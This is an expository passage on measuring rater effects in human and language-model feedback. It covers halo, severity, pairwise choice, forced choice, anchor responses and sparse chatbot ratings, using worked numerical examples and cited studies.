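Language models that score text can show a halo effect too, and a researcher can easily have them rate the same text in different ways. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models from four providers score 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary school examination. Each model scored every essay at least three times on five competencies. Sunkavalli registered the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data, and measured halo as the average correlation between a model's residuals on different competencies after a many-facet Rasch analysis. Across the models, this measure averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49.

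It is unclear whether the language models show more of this than trained human raters do. In the planned comparison, human raters of English essays had residual correlations of 0.00 to 0.07 on one set of essays and 0.26 on another. The language models exceeded the pooled human figure of 0.148 by 0.116, just above the 0.10 margin Sunkavalli had registered. But the people and the models had rated different essays on different criteria. When 11 of the models rated the same English essays on the same criteria as the people, the result reversed.

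| English essays | Language models: median (range) | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 (0.07–0.36) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 (0.27–0.58) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The human raters' residual correlations rose from no higher than 0.26 in the first comparison to at least 0.36 in the second because Sunkavalli analysed people and language models together instead of people alone. A residual correlation therefore depends heavily on which other raters are included. Sunkavalli ran the second comparison after seeing the first and considers the question unresolved.

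Another exploratory test gives more direct evidence of illusory halo. Six of the cheaper models scored each competency in a separate request. The median residual correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and the correlation decreased in five of the six models. The essays were the same, so true halo can't explain the drop. The remaining 0.16 may reflect true halo, or an overall impression of the essay may still have influenced each score.

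### Seven attributes in PRISM

After each PRISM conversation, participants rated seven attributes of the opening response they had scored highest, and how much each had mattered in their choice.

Chen and colleagues found that these reasons were specific to the attribute they named. They modeled each reason using perceived performance on all seven attributes, comparing each participant's ratings across conversations. A reason's standardized association with perceived performance on the same attribute ranged from 0.20 for safety to 0.58 for diversity of viewpoints, while its average association with the other attributes ranged from 0.00 to 0.07. For example, when a participant found a response unusually factual, they also tended to give factuality as a stronger reason for choosing it.

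The perceptions themselves were much harder to tell apart. Chen and colleagues averaged participants' perceptions of each attribute for each language model. Across the models, these averages had a mean correlation of 0.92 between attributes, so a model that participants found factual was usually one they also found creative and safe.

The two findings are compatible because the first is about how perceptions relate to reasons, and the second about how perceptions relate to each other. A halo can raise all seven perceptions together without making the reasons less specific. The analysis of reasons also adjusts for this, because it estimates the effect of each perception while holding the other six constant. However, participants answered both sets of questions together and in similar words, which may have strengthened the match between them.

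The correlation of 0.92 fits both a shared quality factor and a shared halo. Better language models may write answers that are more factual, more creative and safer, or a language model that makes a good general impression may get higher ratings for everything. Averaging over many participants cancels out impressions peculiar to one person but not those that most people share.

To see why the correlation can't settle this, suppose a language model's average rating on an attribute is its true level plus a shared general impression. True levels have a variance of 1 across language models, and the impression has a variance of V and is unrelated to the true levels. If the true levels of two attributes have a correlation of r, then:

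observed correlation = (r + V) / (1 + V)

If there is no halo, V is 0 and r must be 0.92. But r = 0.6 with V = 4 also gives 0.92, as does r = 0 with V = 11.5.

Participants distinguished the attributes to some extent. Chen and colleagues removed each language model's common perceived quality from the ratings and compared the remainders across two halves of the participants. The correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.72, which would be unlikely if people had rated only a general impression. Individual features can still be ambiguous. For example, participants perceived longer responses as more factual and as covering more viewpoints, but those responses may actually have had these qualities, or their length may have created that impression.

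PRISM is also a poor dataset for sorting individual users into Jin and Chiu's two classes. A typical participant rated the attributes of only about six responses, compared with about 30 essays per rater in the smaller TestDaF samples. The participant had already picked each of these responses as the best, so the ratings give little information about how they would rate the attributes of a bad one.

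### Why one thumb is not enough

A halo across criteria is a relationship between ratings, so one thumbs-up or thumbs-down per response can't reveal it. In Jin and Chiu's equation, if there is only one criterion, its difficulty has to be 0 and its thresholds are the common thresholds. Normal and halo raters then have the same formula, and x has no effect on any rating.

Collecting more thumbs doesn't help. Suppose Ana gives equal weight to friendliness and accuracy, but each extra unit of friendliness makes an answer seem 0.6 units more accurate to her. Her overall opinion is:

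0.5 × friendliness + 0.5 × (accuracy + 0.6 × friendliness) = 0.8 × friendliness + 0.5 × accuracy

Ben has no halo but cares more about friendliness than accuracy, with weights of 0.8 and 0.5. If he and Ana are equally severe, any given response has the same chance of a thumbs-up from either of them. A chatbot that learns from their thumbs will therefore count Ana's halo as part of her preferences and become equally warm toward both. Ben wants this, but Ana cares about accuracy as much as friendliness and may end up trusting friendly answers that are wrong.

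To tell a halo effect apart from responses that are good all round, a developer could write a warm and a neutral version of an answer with exactly the same facts, and show each user one of them at random. If the warm version gets higher accuracy ratings, its tone has made it seem more accurate. Asking some users to rate only accuracy and others to rate both accuracy and warmth would show whether rating them together makes the halo effect stronger.

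### Satisfaction that carries over

Even with one thumb per response, a different kind of halo is possible in long use. After three good months with an assistant, Ana might give a thumbs-up to an answer that she would have rejected from an unfamiliar chatbot. This would add a term to the equation for her scores:

score now = usual terms + carry-over × past satisfaction

If the carry-over is positive, Ana's satisfaction spreads from one response to the next, much as an ordinary halo spreads from one quality to another. The counterpart of true halo is an assistant that keeps getting good ratings because its answers are consistently good. Ana may also have learned to write better prompts, or be in a good mood for several weeks. Any of these can produce a run of thumbs-up in a chat log. PRISM can't separate them either, because participants had little time to form an opinion of any one assistant.

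Developers can't safely assume that a halo stays the same over time. In a laboratory study, *Is Halo Error a Property of the Rater* (Murphy and Anhalt, 1992) found that halo was very unstable when raters saw new behaviour from the same people. The average stability coefficient was 0.20, and it was 0.18 when the people changed too. Halo was moderately stable only when raters judged the same people in the same recordings. Long use of one assistant most resembles the first condition, since the assistant stays the same while its answers change. However, the study measured halo across criteria, so it doesn't show whether past satisfaction affects later ratings.

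To test for this carry-over, a developer could randomly give users a better or a worse version of an assistant for several weeks, then show everyone the same anchor response. If users of the better version rate it 70 on average and the others rate it 62, the quality of the response can't explain the gap. Users of the better version could also give the lower ratings, because a mediocre answer may look worse after a series of excellent ones. To look for the cause of the gap, the developer could tell a random half of each group that the anchor response came from an unfamiliar assistant. If the 8-point gap is due to the usual assistant's reputation, it should shrink in that half, but if it is due to the users' mood, it should remain.

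## Do choices between two responses remove the rater's habits?

If three good months have made Ana generous toward her assistant, she may add 8 points to every score she gives it. Her generosity won't affect a choice between two of its answers, because both gain the same 8 points. Ben's harshness doesn't affect his choices for the same reason. Some other habits still affect choices, and choices also lose information that scores contain.

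### What cancels

In the straight-line formula, a user's score is slope × quality + offset, plus an error. Leaving the error aside for now, the gap between one user's scores for answers A and B is:

score_A − score_B = (slope × quality_A + offset) − (slope × quality_B + offset) = slope × (quality_A − quality_B)

When a rater compares two responses, their offset cancels, and a positive slope can't change which response they prefer. Suppose response A has a quality of 1 and response B has a quality of 0. Ana, with a slope of 20 and an offset of 65, scores them 85 and 65. Ben, with a slope of 5 and an offset of 55, scores them 60 and 55. Both would choose A. But the two scores have to come from the same person. If a developer compares Ben's 60 for A with Ana's 65 for B, B wrongly appears better.

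Brown, Inceoglu and Lin (2016) use the same algebra for employee appraisals in *Preventing Rater Biases in 360-Degree Feedback by Forcing Choice*. They point out that a habit cancels out as long as it stays constant within each comparison. Ben can be harsher after a night shift, or about medical advice than about recipes, as long as he is equally harsh on both answers. Adding the same constant to every Bradley-Terry reward also leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, and Kang (2026) shows in *Personalized Alignment Revisited* that this constant can differ for each user and prompt.

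The absolute level of quality cancels along with the rater's offset. If the gap in quality is the same, Ben chooses between two useless answers the same way he chooses between two excellent ones.

### Correcting scores without changing their order

Raj proves a general version of this result for models that predict scores by applying each user's slope and offset to a shared reward. If the slopes are positive, a higher reward always means a higher predicted score. Correcting the slopes and offsets therefore can't change pair accuracy or the best response in any list. It can make the predicted scores more accurate and change the penalty −log P, which depends on the size of the gaps between those scores.

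Slopes can be negative. In PRISM, Raj found that one of 1,394 users had a slightly negative slope after shrinkage, and pair accuracy was 68.34% both with and without individual correction. A clearly negative slope would mean that a user tends to dislike responses that the reward model scores highly, which looks more like a difference in taste than a rating habit.

This kind of correction helps a company predict how Ben will score an answer, but Ben and Ana still get the same answer.

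The result only covers corrections made after the reward model is trained. If a developer corrects the scores and then trains a new model on them, the order can change, because a pooled model combines scores from different people. In the example above, a model trained on Ben's 60 for A and Ana's 65 for B would prefer B, but removing the offsets before training would make it prefer A. Raj therefore treats relabelling and retraining as a separate procedure.

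The result also helps interpret disagreements between a person's scores and rankings. In PRISM-X, the order implied by participants' scores had an average Kendall's tau of 0.57 with their explicit rankings, so roughly 79% of pairs were in the same order. Offsets and positive slopes can't explain the other 21%, which must come from noise or from people approaching the two tasks differently.

### The slope becomes choice consistency

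People don't always choose the answer they usually prefer. With the error back in the formula, the probability of choosing A is:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(slope × (quality_A − quality_B)))

The slope now measures how large a quality difference is relative to the noise in the user's judgment. If Ana only stretches the rating scale, so that her errors and the gaps between her ratings grow by the same factor, her choices stay the same. Her choices still depend on her choice consistency, which is similar to the consistency term in Uto and Ueno's model. When response A is one unit better, a user with a consistency of 2 chooses it 88% of the time, and a user with a consistency of 0.5 chooses it 62% of the time.

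Some researchers instead divide the quality difference by a temperature. In an example from *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), doubling the temperature lowers the share of correct choices from 90% to 75%.

A user who chooses A 62% of the time could be careful with a weak preference or careless with a strong one. *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* (Hess and Train, 2017) explains why choice data can't distinguish these two cases. Suppose Ben has a weight of 2 for brevity, a weight of 1 for step-by-step structure, and a consistency of 0.5. His choices have the same probabilities as those of someone with weights of 1 and 0.5 and a consistency of 1. A developer can learn from his choices that brevity matters twice as much to him as structure, but not how much he cares about either.

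Hess and Train also point out that choices look more random when they depend on factors missing from the model. If Ben cares about British spelling and the reward model doesn't account for spelling, he will seem inconsistent even though his preference is stable.

Developers can fix the scale by convention. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses choices to estimate how a user weighs several kinds of reward. The weights must add up to 1, and a separate temperature parameter captures the overall scale. This can find the right trade-off for each user, but it can't show whether Ben's preferences are weaker than Ana's.

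Other feedback can supply information about scale that choices lack. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that gives each response an average reward and a spread, which reflects disagreement between people. Doubling all the averages and spreads leaves every choice probability unchanged, so the paper adds two labels per response, one for whether it clears a low bar and one for whether it clears a high bar. Suppose the bars are at 0 and 1. A response that clears the low bar 84% of the time and the high bar 50% of the time has an average of 1 and a spread of 1. If it clears the low bar only 69% of the time and the high bar still 50% of the time, the average is still 1 but the spread is 2.

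This method needs fixed standards for what counts as good. Fang and colleagues took their labels from other reward models and language-model judges. If Ben set the standard himself, his severity would affect the labels again. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses information about the strength of each preference, which can improve estimates from limited data, but its rewards still have no natural zero point.

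How consistently raters choose can affect whose preferences a pooled model follows. Suppose Ana picks short answers 95% of the time and Ben picks long ones 60% of the time. If they make equally many choices, they pick short answers 67.5% of the time overall, so the model favours short answers. That may be reasonable if Ben has only a weak preference, but not if he feels as strongly as Ana and clicks carelessly.

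### Other habits that survive

A habit cancels only if it affects both responses equally. Position bias favours one side:

log-odds of choosing the left response = slope × (quality_left − quality_right) + position bias

A user with a bias of 0.4 picks the left of two equally good responses 60% of the time. Kirk and colleagues randomized the positions of the models in PRISM-X, so the bias does not systematically favour one model, but it still affects each choice.

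Shen and colleagues simulated most of their users with language models, showed them each pair of responses in both orders, and kept only the choices that agreed. This removes many choices caused by position, but it also makes users look more consistent than they are. Suppose someone without position bias chooses A 75% of the time, independently each time. They choose A twice in 56% of cases and B twice in 6%, so A wins 90% of the pairs that the developer keeps, which doubles the log-odds of choosing A.

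Users also differ in how readily they declare a tie. Suppose A is one unit better than B, and both Ana and Ben have a consistency of 1. Ana needs to feel a difference of 0.5 units before she picks a response, while Ben needs 2 units.

| User | Chooses A | Tie | Chooses B | A's share if the developer drops ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 62% | 20% | 18% | 77% |
| Ben | 27% | 68% | 5% | 85% |

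Without a tie option, Ana and Ben would both choose A 73% of the time. Dropping the ties makes Ben look more decisive than Ana, although he differs from her only in declaring more ties.

Choices between two responses can also reflect mental shortcuts. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers users who don't fully weigh the responses and partly follow a default, such as favouring familiar formats or concise answers. Suppose Ben would prefer a detailed answer by one unit if he read both carefully. He gives this difference only 30% of its weight, and his default favours the shorter answer by 0.5 units. His log-odds of choosing the detailed answer are 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so he picks it only 45% of the time. A reward model trained on his choices would then score short answers higher for him.

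A rater's choices can sometimes reveal uneven attention. In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must add up to zero. If Ben pays more attention to some pairs than to others, they generally won't, and no single set of rewards fits his choices. But this test can't detect a steady default toward short answers. The paper shows that, without further restrictions, choices aren't enough to separate reward, attention and defaults.

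Choosing between two responses also doesn't remove halo effects, where one quality affects how a rater judges another. If friendliness makes answers seem more accurate to Ana, she favors the friendlier of two answers partly because it seems more accurate. Her choices therefore overstate how much she cares about friendliness, just as her thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings do.

### Forced choice in employee appraisals

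Psychologists use forced choice to prevent rating habits from distorting personality tests and appraisals. In 360-degree feedback, a manager's bosses, peers and subordinates all assess the manager. Brown and colleagues analysed 4,675 of these assessments, including self-assessments, for 922 managers. The questionnaire had 160 statements covering 16 competencies, arranged in blocks of four. One block had statements about being entrepreneurial, drawing accurate conclusions, leading the team and producing imaginative solutions. Raters used a five-point scale to mark how often each statement applied, and also picked the statements in each block that described the manager most and least.

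A Thurstonian item response model turns these rankings into scores by treating each one as a set of choices between two statements. Schulte, Holling and Bürkner (2020), in *Can High-Dimensional Questionnaires Resolve the Ipsativity Issue of Forced-Choice Response Formats?*, give the probability of choosing statement i over statement k as:

P(i over k) = Φ((loading_i × trait_a − loading_k × trait_b − threshold_ik) / √(error variance_i + error variance_k))

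Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which takes the place of the logistic curve in the Bradley-Terry model. Traits a and b are the qualities the statements measure, such as leadership and creativity. The loadings show how strongly each statement reflects its trait, and the threshold accounts for one statement being more popular in general.

Brown and colleagues compared the forced choices with two analyses of the ratings. One took the ratings at face value, and the other added a bias factor, a general tendency that could raise all of a rater's ratings of a manager, some more than others.

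| Result | Plain ratings | Ratings with bias factor | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two raters of the same manager | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Agreement between two raters in the same role, such as two peers | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Average correlation between other people's assessments and matching traits in the manager's personality test | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

In the plain ratings, even unrelated competencies were correlated. The correlation between specialist knowledge and resilience was 0.4–0.5, but it fell to zero when the analysis included a bias factor. Forced choice produced a pattern of correlations similar to that of the bias-factor analysis, so analysing ratings with a suitable model could also achieve most of the improvement.

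Forced choice may have removed some real differences between managers. Two raters of the same manager agreed on the bias factor at 0.24, almost as well as on the plain competency scores. Brown and colleagues suggest that raters exaggerated in similar ways, but some managers may have been better all round. The bias was strongest for statements about effective leadership and weak for statements about spelling or long hours. Forced choice removes such an uneven bias only if the statements in a block are about equally desirable.

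These results don't transfer directly to choices between chatbot responses. The raters chose between statements about one manager, so their general impression of that manager affected all the options. A chatbot user chooses between two responses and can have a different impression of each. To copy the appraisal design, a developer would have to ask users whether "friendly", "accurate" or "creative" best describes a single response. This could reduce halo in attribute ratings like PRISM's, but it wouldn't show which response the user prefers.

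### The loss of absolute levels

Forced choice can show that a manager leads better than she plans without showing whether she is good at either. Traditional scoring produces what psychologists call ipsative scores, which add up to the same total for everyone and so can't be used to compare people.

Jansen and Schulze (2023), in *Linear Factor Analytic Thurstonian Forced-Choice Models*, say newer models make it possible to compare people. But in simulations by Schulte and colleagues, Thurstonian scores were too unreliable in most conditions that resembled practical use. When all the statements were positive, the scores remained partly ipsative even with 30 traits. Mixing positive and negative statements helps recover absolute levels, but it also lets raters choose the more flattering statement, which brings back the bias that forced choice is meant to prevent.

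Measuring only two traits with paired statements poses another problem because, according to *Integration of the Forced-Choice Questionnaire and the Likert Scale*, researchers must set some loadings to their true values, which they usually don't know.

A company that wants to measure Ben's satisfaction with a chatbot could ask him for a score or a thumbs-up/down rating as well as a choice, but it would then have to account for his severity again.

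### Thumbs keep severity in full

With a slope added and severity written as a personal threshold, the Rasch formula for a thumb becomes:

P(up) = 1 / (1 + e^−(slope × quality − threshold))

With a slope of 1, a response of quality 1 gets a thumbs-up 73% of the time from a user whose threshold is 0 and 27% of the time from one whose threshold is 2. The threshold doesn't cancel out because the user is rating a single response, not comparing two.

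The threshold also affects how much a thumbs-up or thumbs-down reveals. In the model from *Designing Customer Feedback for Subscription Boxes* (2026), a rating of a response at the threshold carries 64% as much information as a direct measurement of the user's opinion, but a rating of a response two units above the threshold carries only 13%. A lenient user who approves of almost everything therefore reveals little about which responses are better.

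Differences in severity can even be useful if people share the same tastes and rate the same responses. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) models users who give a thumbs-up to everything that scores above their personal threshold. For example, if three responses have scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, Ana, with a threshold of 0.3, approves of the last two, and Ben, with a threshold of 0.7, approves only of the last. Their combined ratings are enough to order all three responses, which neither user's ratings could do alone.

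A developer who knows who gave each thumb can also cancel severity by comparing thumbs from the same user. Suppose Ben gives a thumbs-up to exactly one of two answers. Under the Rasch formula, the odds that it went to A are:

e^(quality_A − severity) / e^(quality_B − severity) = e^(quality_A − quality_B)

This is the Bradley-Terry formula again. However, pairs where both answers got the same rating don't help, and very harsh or lenient users produce many of them. If Ben gives a thumbs-up 10% of the time, only 18% of his pairs contain one thumbs-up and one thumbs-down, compared with 50% for someone who approves of half the answers. In ordinary chats, the two answers also respond to different prompts, so Ben's ratings may reflect which question was easier to answer well.

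### Which feedback needs a severity model?

| Feedback | Severity | Slope | Absolute level | Severity model needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs from different users | Remains | Affects how sharply thumbs depend on quality | Mixed with severity | Yes |
| Scores from different users | Remains | Stretches or shrinks gaps | Mixed with severity | Yes |
| One user's scores for answers to the same prompt | Cancels in the gaps | Stretches or shrinks gaps | Mixed with severity | Only to estimate satisfaction |
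| One user's choices or rankings | Cancels | Becomes choice consistency | Absent | No |

A developer who only needs to know which of two answers suits Ben better can use his choices, or convert his scores for answers to the same prompt into choices, without estimating how severely he scores. If the feedback includes ties, the model should allow for how readily he declares them.

Keeping the scores may still be worthwhile. In PRISM-X, participants scored a personalized model 1.46 points out of 100 higher than a model trained on pooled feedback, a small but statistically significant difference. Their first-place rankings showed no significant difference between the two.

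## Can severity be measured when users rate only their own chats?

A company that uses scores or thumbs to measure satisfaction has to account for each user's severity, which rater models estimate from responses that several people have rated. Ordinary chats contain almost no such responses. Ana and Ben each write their own prompts, and nobody else rates the answers they get.

### Two explanations for one gap

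Suppose Ana's scores average 80 over three months and Ben's average 60. If we leave out preferences, states and noise for now, each average has three parts:

user's average = overall average + user offset + average quality of the answers the user rated

With an overall average of 70, all of these explanations fit:

| Explanation | Offset (Ana / Ben) | Quality of answers (Ana / Ben) | Average score (Ana / Ben) |
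|---|---|---|---|
| Ben is 20 points harsher | +10 / −10 | 0 / 0 | 80 / 60 |
| Ben gets answers that are 20 points worse | 0 / 0 | +10 / −10 | 80 / 60 |
| Half of each | +5 / −5 | +5 / −5 | 80 / 60 |

We can add any number to Ben's offset and subtract it from the quality of each of his answers without changing any predicted score. Even ten thousand scores from each user would therefore make the two averages more precise but wouldn't show why they differ.

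The answers Ben gets could easily be worse. He may ask harder questions or write in a language that the chatbot handles badly. If the company treats the whole rating gap as harshness and subtracts it, it also removes his complaint from the data.

A model with shrinkage still produces an estimate, because it includes assumptions about how much users differ in harshness and in the average quality of the answers they receive. If the developer assumes a variance of 100 for offsets and 300 for average answer quality, the model attributes 5 of the 20 points to harshness and 15 to worse answers. With the two variances swapped, it attributes 15 points to harshness and 5 to worse answers. The model fits the ratings equally well either way, so the split comes entirely from the developer's assumption.

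### How much linkage is enough?

Examination boards avoid this problem by planning who rates what. The Council of Europe guide calls a dataset connected when every rater, examinee and task is linked to every other, directly or through a chain of shared ratings. Suppose Raters 1 and 2 mark one set of essays, Raters 3 and 4 mark another, and no essay appears in both. If Rater 1 gives lower marks than Rater 3, nobody can tell whether Rater 1 is harsher or had weaker essays.

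The 18 examiners in the guide's own data would have split into three unconnected groups if one of them had not marked two essays from each of the other 17. When users rate only their own private chats, each user is a separate group.

Raters need only a little overlap to be linked. According to Winsteps' *Judging Plans and Experimental Designs*, the only requirement is enough overlap to estimate everything on one scale. In one of the Council of Europe guide's examples, four raters all score one examinee, and each of the other nine examinees has a single rater. The data are still connected, with 13 pairings of rater and examinee instead of 40.

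Precise estimates require more data. Winsteps recommends at least 30 observations for each rater and 10 for each level of the scale. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend having several people, for example three to five, rate each response, but warn that the model can still have problems if one group of raters scores only responses that nobody else scores.

How the overlap is arranged also matters. *Many-Facet Rasch Designs* (DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat, 2023) compares ways of assigning raters to examinees. It recommends that all raters also score the same linking set if most examinees can have only one rater. Even with the linking set, errors were larger than when every examinee had two raters.

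Developers need more overlap than an examination board might, because a board mainly needs the examinee's grade, while a developer who wants to interpret Ben's scores needs an estimate of Ben's severity. Winsteps' *Missing and sparse data considerations* quotes a simulation in which reducing the overlap had little effect on the estimates for examinees and tasks. The estimates for raters were more affected, though still fairly robust.

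### Anchor responses

For a chatbot, the linking set would be anchor responses. The company would occasionally show every user the same prompt and response and ask for a score. If Ana averages 75 on these anchors and Ben averages 65, Ben is 10 points harsher. The other 10 points of the gap in their own chats come from Ben getting answers that are worse or suit him less.

Raj's results give a rough idea of how many anchors this takes. Even after correcting for each user's offset and slope, Raj typically mispredicted PRISM scores by about 23 points. If scores for anchors scatter as widely around a user's usual level, the standard errors are:

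| Anchors per user | Standard error of one user's severity | Standard error of the gap between two users |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 points | 15 points |
| 30 | 4 points | 6 points |
| 100 | 2 points | 3 points |

Five anchors would not reliably reveal a 10-point difference, and even 30 would leave some doubt. The scatter should be somewhat smaller in practice, because Raj's figure includes the reward model's errors. Still, PRISM participants gave only about 46 scores each, so 30 anchors would have taken up about two-thirds of those scores.

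Users don't all have to rate the same anchors, because chains of shared ratings also connect them. However, each link in a chain adds error. If comparisons between neighbouring users have a standard error of 6 points, comparisons between users four links apart have a standard error of 12 points.

Anchors work only if Ben is as strict with them as he is in his own chats. He may be more forgiving about somebody else's tax question, because the answer doesn't affect him. Severity can also vary with the subject, as it did for the mathematics teachers in the study by Molenaar and colleagues.

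The company could instead have a trained annotator score a few answers from each user's real chats, in the same role as the examiner who connected the panel. But the annotator would have to read private conversations and wouldn't know exactly what the user needed. Two answers per user would also be too few for a precise comparison. With an error of 23 points in every score, the estimated difference in severity between Ben and the annotator would also have a standard error of 23 points.

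### Severity is an average

Suppose a company has solved these practical problems, and every user has rated every anchor so many times that no noise remains. The model still needs a definition of severity, which it takes to be the average distance between a user's scores and other people's. Preference is whatever varies around that average.

Consider Chloe, who marks as generously as most people but dislikes the way chatbots write.

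| Rater | Chatbot answer 1 | Chatbot answer 2 | Chatbot answer 3 | Human-written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical user | 80 | 70 | 60 | 75 |
| Ben (harsh) | 65 | 55 | 45 | 60 |
| Chloe (dislikes chatbot prose) | 65 | 55 | 45 | 75 |

If the anchors include only the chatbot answers, Ben and Chloe have identical scores and a severity of 15 points each. Adding the human-written answer distinguishes them, but it also lowers Chloe's severity. With all four answers, her severity is 11.25 points, and the model estimates that she prefers human writing. With equal numbers of chatbot and human answers, her severity would be 7.5 points. Her taste is the same in each case, so the estimate depends partly on which anchors the developer chose.

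More ordinary tastes can cause the same problem. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) extracted complaints, corrections and requests for clarification from real conversations. A language model judged that 47.9% of them contained advice that should apply to everyone asking the same question. The rest included requests such as one for a vegan pasta recipe. If most anchors are recipes with meat, a vegan who scores them low will look like a harsh rater.

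Continued use might help separate harsh raters from unhappy ones, since a satisfied harsh rater should keep using the chatbot. The evidence for this is weak so far. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 developers who used a coding assistant at Google. The average sentiment of a developer's messages over four weeks correlated at only 0.15 with whether they used the assistant in the next four. People may keep using a tool they dislike because their work requires it.

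### Anchoring vignettes

Survey researchers have a similar problem when they ask people to rate their own health or their influence on government. The political scientist Gary King and colleagues developed anchoring vignettes to address it. Respondents rate short descriptions of hypothetical people on the same scale they use for themselves, which shows how they use the scale.

A chatbot company could tell its users about Maria, who asked for a train connection and got the right one on her third attempt. Users would rate how satisfied Maria should be, then rate their own experience.

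| User | Score for Maria | Score for own experience | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70 | 80 | +10 |
| Ben | 50 | 60 | +10 |
| Chloe | 70 | 60 | −10 |

Ben is as satisfied as Ana and just gives lower ratings, while Chloe is dissatisfied. Unlike anchor responses written by a chatbot, the vignette can show this difference because it describes what happened to Maria without showing Chloe any chatbot prose.

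The method assumes that people apply the same standard to Maria as to themselves, which survey researchers call response consistency. It also assumes vignette equivalence, meaning that everyone understands the description in the same way. But Ben may be stricter about his own experience than about a stranger's, and three attempts may seem trivial to one user and infuriating to another. Some later tests in health surveys compared people's ratings with objective measures and rejected these assumptions.

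### Preference and noise

Once a developer has accounted for severity and quality, the remaining differences still mix preference with noise. If Ben scores an answer 20 points lower than the model expects, he may dislike that kind of answer or have read it carelessly. For a set of responses:

variance of the residuals = variance of preferences + variance of noise

Suppose Ben has rated each response once, and his residuals have a variance of 400. Preferences could account for 300 of this, or for 100. Having more people rate the same responses gives a better estimate of each response's quality, but we still have only one observation of Ben's opinion of each.

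Repeated ratings can separate preferences from noise. If Ben rates the same responses again a few weeks later, his preferences should carry over but the noise should differ. A correlation of 0.6 between the two sets of residuals would mean that preferences account for 60% of the variance, or 240, and noise for the other 160.

The time between the two ratings affects this estimate of noise. If Ben remembers his earlier scores and repeats them, the estimate will be too low. If he gives both ratings on the same bad evening, his mood will affect both and be mistaken for a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore recommend repeating items across separate sessions. But if the gap is too long, his taste may have changed, and the calculation will count that change as noise.

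Repetition also can't show whether a stable opinion is about what the developer meant to ask. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest checks such as rewording the question and asking several questions about the same quality.

### A reward model as a common yardstick

Anchors and repeated items take up users' time. A developer can avoid this by using a shared reward model to estimate the quality of every private answer, as Raj does with PRISM. If the reward model scores Ana's and Ben's answers equally on average, the whole 20-point gap counts as a difference in their offsets. If it scores Ben's answers lower, part of the gap counts as a difference in quality.

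This assumes that the reward model measures quality equally well for everyone's prompts. Any difference in quality that it misses becomes part of the offset. If the answers Ben gets are 20 points worse and the reward model detects only half of this, Ben will look 10 points harsher than he is.

Comparing Ana's and Ben's severity requires knowing whether an answer to Ben's tax question deserves a higher reward than an answer to Ana's recipe question. Reward models trained on choices may not get this right, because adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Raj's reward model was also only moderately accurate within prompts, with a pair accuracy of 64% for users it had not seen in training.

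Better predictions of users' scores don't prove that the yardstick works. When Raj shuffled the rewards so that they carried no information about the responses, correcting for users' offsets still improved the predictions. With shuffled rewards, an offset is little more than the user's average score. Ben's low average helps predict that his next score will be low, whether he is harsh or gets poor answers.

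A language model that judges answers directly doesn't have the same problem with constants, but it can miss flaws that users notice. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had language models revise flawed answers with and without feedback describing the flaw. They selected the cases where only the revision made with feedback fixed the flaw, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which revision was better. The table shows how often Gemini chose the fixed answer.

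| Source of the flaws | Revisions by a small model | Revisions by a larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors planted by the researchers | 80.9% | 54.6% |
| Real conversations | 54% | 34% |

The results for real conversations are less certain because human reviewers agreed only weakly with the automatic labels showing which flaws the revisions had fixed (kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for planted errors). Even with planted errors, the judge often did not prefer the corrected answer. If it misses the error that bothered Ben, it will rate the answer he received as good, and his low score will look like severity.

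### Random assignment

Random assignment can make users' experiences comparable without a measure of quality. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, randomly assigned users of Meta's chatbot to one of three versions and compared how often they gave responses a heart, called a "Love" reaction. Harsh and lenient users should be about equally common in each group, so differences in severity largely cancel out. The version trained most strongly to earn hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline.

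This shows which version received more hearts but not how severely Ben rates, because every user still wrote their own prompts. Randomly switching the model that answers Ben would have the same limitation, because his questions might still be harder than Ana's even if both got the same mix of models.

To measure Ben's severity, the company would have to randomize the prompts as well as the responses, for example by having each user rate a random selection from one large pool. Average quality would then differ between users only by chance, even if no two users rated the same response. If quality in the pool has a standard deviation of 15 points, a selection of 30 responses adds an error of about 3 points to each user's average. Fixed anchors avoid this error, but a random selection covers more subjects for the same number of ratings per user. Neither method solves the problem of defining severity,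 since Chloe would look severe in any pool of chatbot answers.

### Who rates, and when?

In ordinary use, people also decide which answers to rate, and they rate very few. Over nine weeks, the developers studied by Nam and colleagues exchanged about 36,000 turns with the coding assistant and gave a thumb up or down to only about 200 (0.6%), or roughly one for every two people. At that rate, an average user would need almost ten years to reach the 30 observations that Winsteps recommends. Users of Meta's chatbot gave a heart to only about 0.1% of responses.

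These ratings are not a random sample of answers. Han and colleagues found that hearts were concentrated in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and that people often used them to close a conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. A user who tends to end chats with a heart will therefore look more lenient than one who leaves without giving one.

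People are also more likely to comment when something goes wrong. Nam and colleagues classified about 7% of turns as negative and 1% as positive. They suggest that users complain because a correction can get them a better answer, while praise often doesn't. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports that only 1.25% of user messages contained positive feedback, since satisfied users often just leave.

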